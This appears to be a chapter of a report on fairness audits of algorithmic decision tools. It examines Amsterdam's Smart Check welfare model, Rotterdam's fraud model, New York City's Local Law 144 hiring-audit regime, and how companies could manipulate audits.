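A developer who tries thousands of models may find one whose gap looks small only by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true gap of 8 percentage points, and the developer tests them on 500 people from each group. Each measured gap would typically be off by about three points. If these errors were independent, the developer would almost certainly find several candidates with a measured gap within half a point of zero. On next year's applicants, their gaps would be about 8 points again. Real candidates are tested on the same sample, so their errors are more alike, which usually weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Cen and colleagues report a related warning from Laufer and colleagues that an alternative may count as less discriminatory only on the data used to find it.

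The remedy is to set aside some data before the search starts. The developer picks one or two models without looking at those data, then uses them to compare each pick with the original model, reporting margins of error for both disparity and performance. If the improvement is real, most of it should also appear in the reserved data. The operator should measure again once the model is in use, because the applicants may change.

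Operators have to apply the same standard to small losses of performance. If an operator dismisses a three-point reduction in disparity as noise, it can't reject the alternative for scoring 0.000001 lower on an accuracy measure. One person Black and colleagues interviewed had worked with modellers who treated a change that small as meaningful, although no ordinary test sample could detect it.

### May a developer use race to choose a model?

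The legal objection is that choosing a model because of its results by race is itself a decision based on race. Many lenders are so worried about this that they keep their model builders away from all group data. A separate team tests the model for disparities and may not share the results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the builders would just be told to change the model, but not how. Another lender gives its builders an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can use it, in case they run it 150 times and work out the demographic information.

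Bartlett and colleagues read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about the firefighters' exam, as making it very risky to adjust a valid model's results by race. Choosing between models is different, because a developer can train many candidates without race as an input and use group data only to compare the finished models. The chosen model still applies a single rule to everybody. Lawyers at some of the lenders in the interviews approved this approach. US employment law also penalises an employer that refuses a less discriminatory alternative, and identifying one requires comparing results by group.

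Using race during training, for example to penalize a model for unequal selection rates, is legally riskier in the United States, even if the finished model never receives race as an input. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate this risk, and several of their interviewees said newer methods of this kind were necessary for complex models. Until a court settles the question, a cautious US developer can get much of the benefit by training many candidate models and comparing their results across groups only afterwards. It should also record every candidate it rejected and why.

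## How well do such audits work in practice?

Amsterdam spent about four years developing a welfare model and took most of the seven steps before letting it affect anyone. The city ended the project because of the test results. New York City has made employers audit hiring tools since 2023, but the law requires only a few of those steps, and the audits have had few visible consequences.

### Smart Check before the pilot

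When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The projected savings were €2.4 million a year, according to one internal document.

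The city gave unusually full access to the investigative non-profit Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review story, covers the history of the project.

The target variable was whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that this label left room for subjective interpretation. The data also had a selective labels problem, because they covered only people the city had already investigated. Over half of these people had a positive label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model was therefore trained on a group with an unusually high share of positive labels, but it had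 to score all applicants.

The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, because postcodes were a likely proxy for ethnic origin. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The city chose the "false positive share" as its fairness measure, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that needless investigations are the main harm, so groups should bear them equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

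| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city's measure, the false positive share, was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. The false positive rate, in the last row, was 1.7 times as high. The ratios differ because, by these figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong, compared with 40% of the others. If a smaller share of a group is blameless, its false positive share can be modest even when each blameless member runs a high risk of being wrongly flagged. The false positive rate would have suited the stated harm better, as it did for the invented benefits agency.

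The first real test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few operators do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

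To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants were recorded as investigation worthy. The developers give each of the 60 a weight of 0.92 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants a weight of 1.125. Among the Western applicants, they give the 50 positive cases a weight of 1.1 each and the 50 negative cases 0.9. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 55%, and a model trained on the weighted records is less likely to associate features typical of migrants with being investigation worthy.

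This nearly closed the gap by nationality. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that includes welfare recipients, objected. Its criticism led the city to reduce the number of inputs and stop using age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, no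 better off.

### What appeared only in use

From June to August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, with consequences for the applicants it flagged. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process did, and was hardly better at identifying the right people to investigate.

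The extra flags probably arose, as Lighthouse Reports explains, because the city had trained the model on records in which most people were investigation worthy, which made a cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for applicants who differed from those in the earlier test. Chance may also have contributed, because 1,600 applicants is a small sample for comparing men and women. If a pilot wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if sex made no difference.

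The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers completely, so the city could no longer compare their screening. The Pulitzer Center reprint describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Parallel review would have been the better design, because it shows whether a change comes from the model or from the people applying.

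The project team wanted another 12 months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he could not have justified a model with such a large bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The early steps caught a good deal. The trial without consequences revealed the bias against migrants before it hurt anyone, and the benchmark showed that the caseworkers were biased too. The pilot then revealed the reversal and the excess of flags. The city could at least have foreseen the excess, since it knew how unrepresentative its labels were. The bias analysis also missed parents, whom the city had not compared with other applicants. The journalists made that comparison and found that full-time parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that reweighting had widened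 the gap.

Reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. A more accurate model can shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, so the process was still unfair. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested using prediction instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Errors in that use would do much less harm.

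Rotterdam took hardly any of these steps. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that from 2017 the city used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills. The city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Journalists later ran that test, after a long fight for the code and data, and found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. The model had selected people for years before anyone outside could check it, much longer than Amsterdam's three-month pilot. Rotterdam no longer uses it.

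### What New York's law asks for

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculation. The auditor reports each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool scores them. The group with the highest figure is the reference group for the impact ratio. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

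| Step | What Amsterdam did | What Local Law 144 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Wrote down the decision and three aims | Nothing; the employer judges whether the law applies |
| Target variable | Named it and admitted that the labels were subjective | Nothing |
| Protected groups | Compared people by sex, age and nationality, but not parenthood | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations |
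| Standard | Equal shares of people wrongly flagged | No limit on the disparity |
| Measurement | A trial without consequences, then a live pilot | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, once a year |
| Test of justification | Compared the model with caseworkers and tried a reweighted version | Nothing |
| Report and follow-up | Entered the model in a public register and ended the pilot | A published summary, with no duty to act on it |

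The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool predicts performance at work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Calculating the impact ratio from the share of each group scoring above the median can hide a disparity in who is selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

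The definition of a covered tool also gives employers a lot of discretion over whether they need an audit. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same model on the same applicants, and only the one that described the score as its main criterion would need an audit.

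### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13, and only 11 had published both.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The 5% figure (18 of 391) is therefore a share of the employers searched, although Galdón-Clavell cites it as a share of those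 the law covers. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results could differ for warehouses or restaurants.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They describe problems at almost every stage:

- In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.
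- About three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but 16% used test data, which the law permits when there is too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function.
- Employers may rely on data that a vendor has pooled from many clients, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer whose name was on the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to contain results from the same underlying analyses of one vendor's tools.
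- Some employers or auditors put the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

Missing data can easily change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of the most selected group, an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 40 applicants did not give their race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 50 of 140 and the ratio 0.65. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.17. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same racial and gender mix as the others, the figure would be 28%.

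### Do few bad results mean fair tools?

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are more compatible than they look, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be chance results from small groups, so 53% isn't the share of tools that are unfair.

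Low ratios are still rare, possibly because the tools are fair. Wright and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because of interviews reported in *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024). In those interviews, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. They have a commercial interest in that view, but they have also seen unpublished results.

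Selective publication is a better explanation. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio may save money by not publishing, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation would be about $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

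Another explanation for the good ratios is that the test is narrow. This is the best documented explanation because anyone can check it in the reports. Pooled data, median scores and missing groups can all produce a good ratio for a tool that does badly at a particular employer, as pooling did in the pymetrics records. Narrowness and selective publication probably both play a part, so the published ratios can't show how fair New York's hiring tools are, individually or as a group.

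### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

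Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account fits the law firm's. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

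Those refusals may matter more than the promises, because a system that depends on complaints will receive few. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored their application, let alone whether the law covers the tool.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. But the department also enforces many other consumer and labour rules, so hiring tools may get only a small part of its attention. The law was still in force in August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discussed it alongside the Comptroller's findings.

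### How a well-designed audit can still fail

Better rules would fix some of New York's problems, such as the use of the median. Others arise from the relationship between the auditor and the company, and could undermine even an audit that follows all seven steps.

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, but the employer or its vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a bad result may lose the next contract, and a client can look for a more lenient one. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. Clients may have withheld failing audits, so this doesn't prove that payment influenced the verdicts. But in air quality monitoring, as Wright and colleagues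 note, researchers have found false data from both regulated firms and their third-party auditors. A regulator could weaken the incentive to please clients by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee it charges every company.

Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors may be unable to see the model or its training data. The Barcelona employment agency had the same problem with its recruitment platform. Amsterdam offers a partial solution. Privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals. This took eight months and required trust. The city could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but an auditor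 who receives only totals would find manipulation hard to detect.

More access to a model doesn't always settle whether it discriminates. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated an auditor who queries a model one person at a time and stops once the evidence for a pass or a fail is strong enough. When the true disparity was close to the permitted limit, the auditor often ran out of queries without reaching a verdict. Seeing scores as well as decisions could save many queries in comparisons of selection rates, but it helped less with true positive rates. Queries alone could not have revealed the fault in the hospital program that predicted costs instead of health, because finding it required data on how ill the patients were.

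A company that supplies the data for an audit can skew the result without falsifying any numbers. It can pick a favourable year, leave out a troublesome client or, in New York, use invented applicants when real ones are too few. An auditor should therefore specify the period and population in advance and ask for every record that fits. The auditor should then check the number of records against another source, such as the number of applications in the employer's payroll or recruitment system. If the company refuses this request, the auditor should state that next to the result in the report.

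An audit describes the model that the auditor saw. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much a dishonest company could change that model after the audit. In their theory, the auditor records the model's decisions about a limited number of people, and the company then deploys a different model that makes the same decisions only for those people.

Suppose the model scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women and approves 500 of each. The auditor checks 200 people, chosen to limit later manipulation as much as possible, such as 100 men whom the model refused and 100 women whom it approved. The company can then keep those 200 decisions and change the model to approve every other man and refuse every other woman. The new model approves 900 men and 100 women, so a system that passed with equal approval rates now has a gap of 80 percentage points. Checking more people reduces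 the room for manipulation, but doesn't remove it until the auditor has checked everyone whose decision the company would want to change.

This worst case assumes a company that wants to discriminate, can build a model to fit any pattern of decisions and faces no later check. When Verma and colleagues tried the strategy with ordinary models, the gaps were smaller than in the theory. The weakness also has a fairly simple remedy. The auditor can keep a sealed copy of the approved model, run it on a random sample of later applicants and compare its decisions with the decisions those applicants received. If the company doesn't know which applicants will be in the sample, it can't prepare for them.

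Honest changes are probably more common, such as when a vendor updates its software, an employer moves a cut-off or different people start to apply. The bias in Amsterdam's system reversed within about a year of the first test, without any bad faith. New York's annual audits should catch some of these changes, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even with both reports, readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

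### Is a limited audit a reasonable first step?

A law like New York's can be defended as a first step. It made figures about commercial hiring tools public, created paid work for at least 11 audit firms, and gave researchers the documents they needed to find its faults. Even a crude ratio can reveal that a tool selects one group at half the rate of another. Requiring a full audit from the start might have been impractical, since experts still disagree about access, data and standards.

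The law has also changed some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others stopped using them altogether, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited is unclear, because recruiters have biases too and the law doesn't require anyone to measure them.

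The main objection is that a weak audit can do harm by reassuring people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An applicant or a busy regulator could easily take the vendor's claim at face value, and an employer might feel less need to commission a better audit.

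On balance, a limited audit seems worth requiring if outsiders can see which employers haven't done one and what the results leave out. New York could get much closer to that without settling the hard disputes about fairness. It could require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses a scoring or selection tool, and to explain any claim that the tool is exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the city before using the tool, and that the city keep all reports, old and new, in a single public archive. They also recommend that auditors report selection rates for people who gave no race or sex, and measure disparities across the whole range of scores. The employer or its vendor should already have most of the data for this.
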